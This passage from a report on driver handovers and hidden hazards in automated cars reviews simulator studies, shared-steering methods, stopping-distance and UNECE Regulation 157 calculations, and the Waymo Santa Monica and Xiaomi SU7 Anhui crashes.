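In a silent failure, the car issues no takeover request, so designing better requests doesn't help. But if the car continuously displays what it has detected, the driver may notice that something is missing. This doesn't require the car to detect its own error, so it is one of the few aids that could work when every runtime monitor fails.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested the idea with 48 drivers in a moving simulator of a Level 2 car. All of them owned a car with driver assistance or said they were familiar with it. The researchers divided them into four groups:

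| Group | What the head-up display showed |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Nothing extra |
| Objects | Labelled boxes around what the car had detected: yellow for signs and traffic lights, blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles |
| Path | A green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping distance |
| Both | The boxes and the path together |

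Half of the drivers in the experiment drove by day and half at night. Each driver experienced six silent failures on a city route. In three, the hazard was visible from the start: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and a construction zone. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first. In one, for example, an advertising board hid a pedestrian. The hazard, or a clue to it, was in view for 8 to 15 seconds.

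The researchers staged the failures by recording the drives in advance and editing what the display showed. The box that should have surrounded the hazard was missing, or the green line ran straight through the hazard, or both. No alarm sounded. The drivers had practised with one such failure, so they knew what could happen.

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events analysed, about 85 per cent. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they took over (p = 0.2) or how early. Lighting and visibility mattered much more. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible from the start.

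The displays did change what drivers reported. Those who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.6 points higher than the comparison group, on a scale where the average was 5.2. Adding the path to the boxes removed most of this gain, perhaps because it cluttered the view. Drivers who saw the path, with or without boxes, rated their trust in the system 16 to 21 points higher, on a scale where answers ran from 0 to 91. This is worrying because the system kept failing during the experiment, and the same display that could reveal an error also made drivers more confident in the car.

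Wang and colleagues conclude from a statistical model that the displays helped indirectly by raising drivers' awareness, and that drivers with higher awareness took over more often. This is plausible but weakly supported, because drivers rated their awareness after each event. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian will naturally feel more aware than someone who has just hit one. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome may have influenced the ratings. They also describe drivers as more aware at night, but their tables show lower awareness then.

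With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment had a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it may have missed a direct benefit of the displays. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved takeovers in silent failures.

The 85 per cent figure probably overstates safety. A takeover counted as a success once the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond 10 per cent of its travel, and the simulator then skipped the rest of the event as if the driver had avoided the hazard. The average takeover came only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 50 km/h that leaves 15 metres, and stopping under hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 12 metres. A driver who took over a third of a second later than average would have hit the hazard unless steering helped, but would still have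 been counted as a success.

### Returning the steering gradually

Most handovers switch control abruptly. The system steers until the driver takes over, and then it stops. A driver who has just looked up may turn the wheel too far and then overcorrect. With shared control, the car's motor and the driver's hands act on the steering wheel together for a while. In a simple version, the motor applies a turning force

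$$T_{\text{car}} = k\,(\theta_{\text{plan}} - \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the wheel's actual angle, $\theta_{\text{plan}}$ is the angle the car would choose, and $k$ sets how strongly the motor insists. If $k$ is 0.1 newton metres per degree and the driver turns 10 degrees further than planned, the wheel pushes back with 1 newton metre, which the driver can feel and easily overcome. The car hands over by lowering $k$ to zero.

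In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2020) adjusted the steering wheel's force to the driver's condition. While measurements of the driver's attention, muscle activity and steering suggested poor control, the wheel guided the driver's hands along the right path. As the driver recovered, the system switched to small corrections and then released the wheel. The researchers compared this with a steering force that faded out at a fixed rate.

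Twenty-six people tried both methods in a real car on a closed three-lane track at 36 km/h. With the adaptive force, their steering was stable 4.4 seconds after the request, compared with 8.0 seconds when the force faded out at a fixed rate. In a lane change, the times were 4.4 and 7.9 seconds. These times are longer than most takeover times because Lv and colleagues measured until the steering had settled, rather than until the driver first acted. Settled steering is a better test of whether someone is ready to drive. However, the experiment included no emergencies, and the car drove far below motorway speed.

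In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), shared control improved safety overall among 32 drivers in a simulator. But when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly, shared control widened the differences between drivers, mainly because some found the system mentally demanding to work with. Zhou and colleagues suggest training. A driver who first encounters shared steering in an emergency may well mistake the force on the wheel for a fault.

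Guidance from the car helps only if the car's plan is safe. At the roadworks in the earlier example, the wheel would pull the driver's hands towards the barrier. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of error in a simulator. Twenty-four people repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, controlling only the steering. On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning.

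In one mode, the driver and car steered together throughout. In the other, the driver took over completely by applying more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel, and the car gradually resumed steering after the driver had eased off for a second. Drivers did better when they shared the steering, even though the car was pulling in the wrong direction. They reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner and kept a time to collision that was 0.35 standard deviations longer.

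The difference in reaction is probably exaggerated, because George and colleagues identified a response by opposing forces on the wheel in one mode and by the transfer of control in the other. Time to collision doesn't have this problem, and it improved modestly. The researchers had also warned participants that the system might cause collisions. The result still supports the earlier argument for keeping a Level 2 driver's hands on the wheel, since someone who is already steering can correct an error without first grasping the wheel.

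Participants liked gentle guidance from the steering wheel when it matched their intentions, but some felt that strong forces took control away from them. One participant felt less responsible when the wheel seemed to force a movement. A manufacturer that expects the driver to take responsibility for a crash should therefore keep the forces easy to overcome.

UNECE's Level 3 rules allow a steering aid that fades out, so returning the steering to the driver gradually should be possible if the transition is brief and the driver is clearly in charge.

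### Blending plans in Diffusion-SAFE

Mixing two steering commands can be dangerous even if each is safe. If the driver steers left around an obstacle and the automation steers right, the average leads straight into it. *Diffusion-SAFE* (Fan and Kennedy, 2025) avoids this by blending whole plans instead. Its system mainly takes control from a person who is about to make a mistake and gives it to the machine, which is the reverse of a takeover request.

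It uses two diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from examples and can then turn pure noise into a new one. One model learned from ordinary human driving, including mistakes, and predicts what the driver will do. The other learned only from safe, smooth drives and acts as the copilot.

Ten times a second is the basic time step. From the last two seconds of driving, the first model generates 15 possible continuations for the next three seconds. A simple model of the car's motion converts each into a path. The system then looks up $V$, the distance from each point on the path to the nearest track edge or obstacle, which is negative if the point is off the track or inside an obstacle. The risk score is

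$$\mathcal{R} = P\left(\min_k V(p_k) \le 0\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the car's predicted position at step $k$. In practice this is the share of the 15 paths that leave the safe area at any point. The copilot steps in when the score exceeds 0.5, so at least eight paths must be unsafe.

To blend the plans, the system adds noise to the driver's predicted plan:

$$x_\rho = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\rho}\;x_{\text{human}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\rho}\;\xi$$

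Here $\xi$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_\rho$, the share of the original plan that survives, shrinks as $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1. The copilot then removes the noise in steps, pushing the plan away from edges and obstacles at each one. The result stays close to what the driver intended if the noise is small, but at $\rho = 1$ nothing of the driver's plan remains and the copilot has full control. During a handover, $\rho$ rises from 0.3 to 1, which took about 0.8 seconds in one example.

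Fan and Kennedy compared this with simpler methods in a racing simulator. They counted a handover as successful if the car stayed on the track and hit nothing until the copilot had full control. They measured jerkiness as the average change in the steering and speed commands from one step to the next.

| Method | Successful handovers | Collisions | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-SAFE | 93% | 4% | 0.08 |
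| The same without the safety correction | 84% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Abrupt switch to the copilot | 89% | 6% | 0.52 |
| Averaging the two commands | 76% | 16% | 0.23 |

An abrupt switch was nearly as safe as Diffusion-SAFE but more than six times as jerky, and averaging was the least safe. Whether a gradual handover is better than a sudden one therefore depends on what the system does during the transition.

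Seven per cent of handovers failed in simulation, and 13 per cent failed with a small real race car. The simulated handovers failed mainly because the copilot stepped in too late. On sharp, sudden bends, the risk score passed 0.5 only when the copilot could no longer save the car within its 1.5-second plan. In other cases, the driver's plan was so far off the track that the first, mild stage of blending could not correct it enough. On the real car, noisy position measurements and slow joystick signals added 0.1 to 0.2 seconds of delay, which made late interventions worse.

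The failure rates also leave out some dangerous cases, because Fan and Kennedy counted only handovers that the system had started. If the car left the track without the risk score ever passing 0.5, that would not count as a failed handover. The system had a complete map of the track and its obstacles. On a public road, an outdated map would cause errors in both the risk score and the safety correction.

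Engineers could perhaps run the method in reverse, starting with the machine's plan and giving the driver more influence as their predicted steering becomes safe. That would test whether the driver is fit to drive before the car hands over control, which checking for a hand on the wheel cannot do. But the car would have to keep driving safely while the driver gets ready, which takes several seconds for someone who has been reading. The copilot in Diffusion-SAFE can produce a plan in about a quarter of a second.

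## Objects that appear too late for a handover

With the best warning that Chu and colleagues tested, drivers still needed 1.38 seconds on average to start steering or braking. A child who runs out from behind a parked car may leave less time than that.

An object may be hidden until the last moment, so that neither the car's sensors nor a person inside could have detected it earlier. The system may also be slow to recognise an object that is in view, as in Tempe, where Uber's car detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her.

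To determine whether an object was hidden or the system recognised it late, an investigator needs to know when the object came into the line of sight and when the system recognised it. If the two times nearly coincide, the object was hidden, and only a slower approach or a warning from outside the car could have gained time. If they are seconds apart, the system recognised the object late, and an attentive driver could have used those seconds. A company's statement that an object appeared "suddenly" could describe either case.

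### How far a car travels before it stops

A car covers $v\,t_r$ metres while whoever is driving reacts, where $v$ is its speed and $t_r$ the reaction time. If it then brakes at a steady rate $a$, it stops after $v/a$ seconds. Its average speed during the braking is $v/2$, so the braking takes $v^2/(2a)$ metres. The total stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose a child steps out 15 metres ahead on a dry road and the car can brake at 8 m/s². An automatic system might begin to brake after 0.3 seconds and an attentive driver after one second. A driver who must first take over needs about three seconds, made up of 0.3 seconds for the system to detect the child and give a warning, and 2.7 seconds for an average takeover. If the car cannot stop within the distance $D$ to the child but has begun to brake, it hits the child at

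$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,(D - v\,t_r)}$$

| Who reacts | Stopping distance from 30 km/h | Speed at the child | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Speed at the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 6.8 m | Stops in time | 16.2 m | 16 km/h |
| Attentive driver | 12.7 m | Stops in time | 25.9 m | 48 km/h |
| Driver who must take over | 29.3 m | 30 km/h | 53.7 m | 50 km/h |

A car travelling at 50 km/h takes 1.1 seconds to reach a child who appears 15 metres ahead, and a driver who was reading is still looking up by then. Braking takes 12 of those metres, which leaves 0.2 seconds for detection, warning and takeover. At 30 km/h, 1.3 seconds are left, which is enough for an attentive driver but less than half as long as an average takeover. A handover would take too long at both speeds, so the car has to brake or steer by itself.

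From an initial speed of 50 km/h, the automatic system also hits the child, but at a much lower speed than the attentive driver does. Impact energy grows with the square of the speed, so it is about a ninth as large at 16 km/h as at 48 km/h.

Steering around an object becomes more useful than braking as speed rises. A car that accelerates sideways at 5 m/s² shifts two metres in 0.9 seconds, whatever its forward speed. At 50 km/h it travels 12 metres forward in that time, about the same distance it needs to brake to a stop. At 130 km/h it travels 32 metres during the swerve but needs 82 metres to stop. These figures leave out the time needed to turn the wheel and straighten up again, and the space beside the car has to be empty.

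UNECE limits when a Level 3 car may swerve. The system should aim not to swerve across a lane marking if the danger was already within its declared sensor range before a collision became imminent, so manufacturers are not supposed to rely on swerving to make up for recognizing a danger late.

### What UN Regulation 157 counts as avoidable

Under the same regulation, a Level 3 system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead, UNECE defines this with a formula. The car must avoid the collision if

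$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where TTC is the time to collision in seconds and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in metres per second. The clock starts when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The rule applies if that vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

This is the stopping-distance formula again, with the closing speed in place of the car's speed and both sides divided by the closing speed. It corresponds to a 0.35-second delay followed by braking at 6 m/s².

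A car is travelling at 110 km/h when a van moves into its lane at 80 km/h. The closing speed is 8.3 m/s, so the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. If the van crosses the line 10 metres ahead, the car must avoid it. The gap shrinks to 7.1 metres during the 0.35-second delay, then by another 5.8 metres as the car slows to the van's speed, leaving 1.3 metres. If the van crosses the line 8 metres ahead, UNECE accepts that the car may hit it, but the system must not switch itself off or stop trying to avoid the van.

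In situations that no specific rule covers, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". UNECE offers two mathematical models of that driver as guidance.

The first model's driver ignores normal wandering within a lane, up to 0.375 metres from the centre. Beyond that, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the cut-in, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds to reach full braking at 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². For the van in the example, suppose it drifts sideways at a steady 1 m/s and its wheels start 0.75 metres from the lane marking:

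| Time | Event | Gap to the van |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The van is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | 15.6 m |
| 0.40 s | The driver has recognised the cut-in | 12.3 m |
| 0.68 s | The van's wheel is 0.3 m past the marking | 10.0 m |
| 1.15 s | The driver starts to brake | 6.0 m |
| 1.75 s | The brakes reach full force | 1.5 m |
| 2.06 s | The car hits the van at a closing speed of 13 km/h | 0 m |

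The driver in the second model anticipates a conflict by checking whether the two paths will meet. The driver then compares the gap with two distances, one that allows comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and one that would require 6 m/s², and brakes harder the smaller the gap is. The reaction time is again 0.75 seconds, but it starts when the van begins to drift towards the car. In the example, this driver brakes almost 0.8 seconds earlier than the driver in the first model and stays more than two metres behind the van.

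The same cut-in is therefore preventable under only one of the two models. Here the formula requires the car to avoid the van, so the choice of model makes no difference. Where there is no formula, whether a crash counts as the system's failure could depend on which model the maker chooses. UNECE also expects automated systems to prevent some collisions that its model drivers cannot.

The regulation requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who is crossing unobstructed at no more than 5 km/h, roughly in line with the middle of the car. At higher speeds, the system only has to reduce the potential for a collision. These limits are reasonable for the motorways that the regulation covers, but the "unobstructed" condition excludes a child hidden behind a parked car, which is the most important case in a city.

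### What automatic emergency braking leaves out

Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver or the main system has not done enough. It needs no handover, so it is the obvious protection when time is short. But hard braking is justified only when a collision is certain enough, which is difficult to determine at high speed.

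To stop in time, a car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a deceleration $a$ must start braking at least $v/(2a)$ seconds before it would reach the obstacle. At 8 m/s², that is 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.3 seconds at 130 km/h. At either speed, a driver could still steer around the obstacle when it is 0.9 seconds away. On a motorway, a system that braked early enough to stop would therefore often brake for drivers who were about to change lane. If the system brakes only when the obstacle is 1.2 seconds away, a car travelling at 130 km/h still hits it at 89 km/h.

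The function also responds only to certain objects. According to the carmaker Xiaomi, quoted by the Chinese-language news site Wenxuecity (2025), the system in its SU7 Standard works between 8 and 135 km/h and reacts to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers, but not to traffic cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals. Xiaomi says emergency braking in similarly equipped cars works much the same way. Such a limit is deliberate, because recognising three kinds of object reliably is easier than deciding whether any unknown shape is solid, and each wrong decision means needless hard braking. However, owners may assume the car will brake for anything in the road.

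Even for a listed object, the car brakes only if the software detects the object with enough confidence, and Ford's software did not do so in the Philadelphia crash. In many cars, the driver can also cancel the braking by steering sharply or pressing the accelerator. This is useful when the system is wrong, but a startled driver can also do it by reflex, which is dangerous.

### Driving for what cannot be seen

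Emergency braking starts only once an object is visible. To deal with a hidden child, the car has to choose its speed beforehand.

A planner can allow for hidden road users by finding every edge where something blocks the sensors' view, such as the corner of a parked van, and assuming that a road user is just behind it. It then works out where that road user could be at each moment over the next few seconds and picks a speed at which the car could still stop before reaching any of those places.

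For a row of parked cars, the calculation is short. Let $c$ be the sideways distance between the parked cars and the path of the moving car, and $u$ the child's speed. The child needs $c/u$ seconds to reach the path. If the child appears far enough ahead, the car can stop. If the child appears very late, the front of the car has already gone past. The car avoids hitting the child with its front in every case if its stopping distance is no longer than the distance it would cover in those $c/u$ seconds:

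$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le v\,\frac{c}{u} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \le 2a\left(\frac{c}{u} - t_r\right)$$

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the highest safe speeds are:

| Space between the parked cars and the car's path | Child walks at 1.5 m/s | Child runs at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 21 km/h | 2 km/h |
| 2 m | 60 km/h | 21 km/h |
| 3 m | 98 km/h | 40 km/h |

Moving one metre further from the parked cars allows a much higher safe speed, so a good planner adjusts the car's position in the lane as well as its speed. At one or two metres from the parked cars, a human driver with a one-second reaction time has no safe speed if a child runs out. People who drive down such streets at 30 km/h accept a small risk that a child will run out at the worst moment.

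A driverless car would also take some of that risk, because few passengers or following drivers would tolerate a speed of 2 km/h. The methods below differ mainly in how much they assume about the hidden person.

#### Set-based prediction

With set-based prediction, the car computes every position that a road user could reach, given limits on speed and acceleration. A pedestrian who runs at up to 3 m/s could be anywhere within 1.5 metres of the starting point after half a second, and within 3 metres after one second. The planner then avoids the whole region. This guarantees that the car won't hit the road user, as long as the limits are right and the car has mapped the hidden area correctly.

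The regions grow quickly, so a simple version would make the car stop at almost every corner. The car can use earlier sensor data to shrink them. If the sensors saw an empty gap between two vans a second ago and have watched its entrances since, nobody can be standing there now. The car can also assume that other drivers obey some traffic rules, such as not driving against the traffic, but each such assumption weakens the guarantee.

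#### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Researchers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017. It is a set of formal rules for how a careful car should behave if others stay within reasonable limits. One rule sets the minimum gap to the vehicle in front:

$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

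The formula assumes the worst case within those limits, in which the car behind accelerates at $a_{\text{acc}}$ throughout its reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes only at $b_{\min}$, while the vehicle in front, travelling at $v_f$, brakes at $b_{\max}$. If both travel at 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking at 4 and 8 m/s², the gap must be about 23 metres. UNECE requires a Level 3 car to keep at least 20.8 metres at that speed.

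Another rule is to take care where visibility is limited. Engineers choose the highest speed at which a hidden pedestrian might reasonably move, and the car drives slowly enough to avoid anyone within that limit. If a child runs faster and the car hits her, the car is not to blame under the rules, because it followed them. The limit makes the system practical to drive with, but much depends on who chooses it, since a limit based on walking adults would be too low outside a school.

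#### Learned methods

Newer planners use neural networks to estimate how likely it is that someone is behind each obstacle. A network can learn that children often appear near ice-cream vans and rarely beside a motorway noise barrier. It can also learn from how other road users behave, since a car in the next lane that brakes for no visible reason may have a pedestrian in front of it. Some researchers instead train a planner in simulation, penalising it for collisions and needless delay, until it learns to slow down near blind corners.

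These methods keep traffic moving better than worst-case planning does, but they cannot give the same guarantee. Collisions with hidden children are rare, so the training data contain few of them, and the network may produce confident predictions for a street unlike any in that data. A sensible combination is for the network to set the normal speed and a set-based check to cap it where a mistake would be deadly.

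### Warnings by radio and the cost of slowing down

Another vehicle or a camera on a lamp post may have a clear view of the child. It can broadcast her position by radio, and the approaching car can brake before she comes into view. If the message takes a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres before receiving it. A warning one second before she appears would add almost 14 metres to the 15 in the earlier example, giving the automatic system more than enough room to stop.

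A radio warning from one vehicle to another works only if both have compatible radios, so if a share $p$ of vehicles have them, it works in at most $p^2$ of encounters. That is at most one encounter in 100 when a tenth of vehicles are equipped, and one in four when half are. A warning from a roadside unit needs only the approaching car to have a radio, so cities could start by installing units on the streets around schools. Because some vehicles will have no radio, the absence of a warning must never count as evidence that the road is clear.

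Without such help, the car has to slow down. On a 200-metre street lined with parked cars, driving at 30 km/h instead of 50 adds about 10 seconds. Ten such streets add a little over a minute and a half to a journey. That delay is small compared with the difference between hitting a child at 16 km/h and stopping in time. The total delay is larger across a whole city, and a car that slows for every parked vehicle may provoke the drivers behind it into risky overtaking. It makes sense to be most cautious where children are likely, and a school at drop-off time is about the easiest such place to identify.

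### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 at about 8.30 am, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video from the school and the car.

The robotaxi had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services.

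The limit at that spot was 25 mph (40 km/h), but a 15 mph (24 km/h) zone ended about 12 metres earlier. The speed is consistent with a car leaving the slower zone at its limit and accelerating gently, though the NTSB does not say so.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV and slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. Waymo says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The NTSB gives no impact speed, so both figures come from Waymo alone, and its post does not name the paper behind the model.

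If the car and the modelled human both brake at 8 m/s² and the car took 0.3 seconds to start braking, these figures imply that the girl appeared roughly 5.4 metres ahead and that the human started to brake about a quarter of a second after the car did. The human's reaction time would then be under 0.6 seconds, which is quick for a person, so Waymo does not seem to have compared its car with a slow driver.

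The reconstruction also gives some support to the claim that she was hidden. The impact comes about 0.9 seconds after she appears, and a child running at 3 m/s covers 2.7 metres in that time. That distance is roughly a metre of clearance plus most of the car's width, which is consistent with a girl who came from the left and was hit near the right headlight. If she moved more slowly, she would have been in view for longer while covering the same distance.

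But on the same figures, the car needed less than half a metre more to stop. From 16 mph it would have stopped in time. The modelled human, with slower reactions, would have stopped in time from 13 mph (21 km/h). Changing the car's assumed reaction time by 0.2 seconds in either direction changes the 13 mph figure by less than 1 mph. So a human driver passing the queue only 4 mph slower than the robotaxi could have avoided the girl unaided.

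This supports the main objection to Waymo's comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that such models start only when the child becomes visible and leave out whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously. He wants companies to compare their cars with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the risks of the scene, and points out that a child stepping out between vehicles is an ordinary event at school drop-off. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

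In Waymo's favour, the car was driving well below the posted limit, and many human drivers would have gone faster. *Better Than Whom?*, a Changing Lanes newsletter article on how to judge robotaxis, describes an always-attentive driver as a demanding standard in itself. Waymo's comparison is probably a sound measure of how fast its car reacts. But it does not show that the car was driving carefully enough beforehand, and that decides whether there is a collision when a child is hidden behind a vehicle.

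NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The notice that opened the investigation, *ODI Resume* (2026), mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, including the SUV that hid the girl, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference matters a little because double-parked cars outside a school are a clearer sign than a queue that children are getting out.

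Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video so people can see what the girl was doing before she emerged. NHTSA has asked Waymo for video from the 30 seconds before such collisions, along with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. This material would show whether the car's planning accounted for a hidden child. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes NHTSA's questions but not Waymo's answers. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned the investigation in November 2026 without reporting an outcome.

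### The barrier in Anhui

The Xiaomi crash of 29 March 2025 closely resembles the roadworks example used in the earlier sections. A Xiaomi SU7 Standard was driving at night on a motorway in Anhui province, China, with its supervised driving system, Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), switched on. Roadworks had diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, and all three people in it died.

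Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, reproduces the timeline that Xiaomi published from preliminary data:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver has NOA on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | The car asks the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and starts to slow down |
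| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal to 31 per cent |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers slightly right, with the pedal at 38 per cent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at an estimated 97 km/h |

The driver took over about a second after the warning, far faster than the average in takeover experiments, but still hit the barrier. The timeline is in whole seconds, which is too coarse to show whether the barrier was still far enough away at that point for anyone to avoid it.

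*三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), an article in the Chinese newspaper Modern Express, reports that the barrier was about 64 metres away when the Xiaomi SU7 issued its warning. *小米SU7事故后* (2025), from the Southern Metropolis Daily, also reports that the car recognised the obstacle about two seconds before impact. At 116 km/h, braking at 8 m/s² takes 65 metres, so the car would have needed to brake fully at the moment of the warning, leaving the driver no time to react. A driver who braked fully one second later would have hit the barrier at about 83 km/h.

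If the impact came four seconds after the warning, the upper end of Xiaomi's range, the car was roughly 120 metres from the barrier when it gave the warning. Full braking one second later would have stopped the car in 97 metres. The driver pressed the brake pedal less than halfway, which might be because they had only a second to understand that there was a concrete wall ahead on a dark road. Xiaomi's system could have braked fully a second earlier, when it gave the warning.

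The barrier stood on the road, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it was hidden. The car warned of an obstacle, so it seems to have recognized the barrier late rather than met one that appeared late. Darkness may have contributed. According to Wenxuecity, the Standard version relied on cameras and one type of forward-looking radar, while a more expensive version also had lidar, which does not need daylight.

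Emergency braking did not activate, according to *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸*. The car's speed was within the system's range, but a concrete barrier is not one of the three kinds of object Xiaomi lists. Industry commentators quoted by Wenxuecity suspect instead that the car recognised the obstacle too late for the brakes to activate. Either way, the driver was the only remaining protection and had two to four seconds to act.

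Experts interviewed by 南方都市报 want carmakers to upload emergency-braking and takeover records in real time to an independent body, so that investigators do not depend on the manufacturer's summary. They also want carmakers to publish how their systems perform in extreme situations. Both measures would have helped in this case, because the most important number, the distance at the time of the warning, comes from press reports.

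A map update or a roadside transmitter could also have reported the barrier well before the car's sensors could detect it. To give ten seconds of warning at 116 km/h, the message must reach the car about 320 metres before the barrier, which is easy to arrange when the obstacle does not move.
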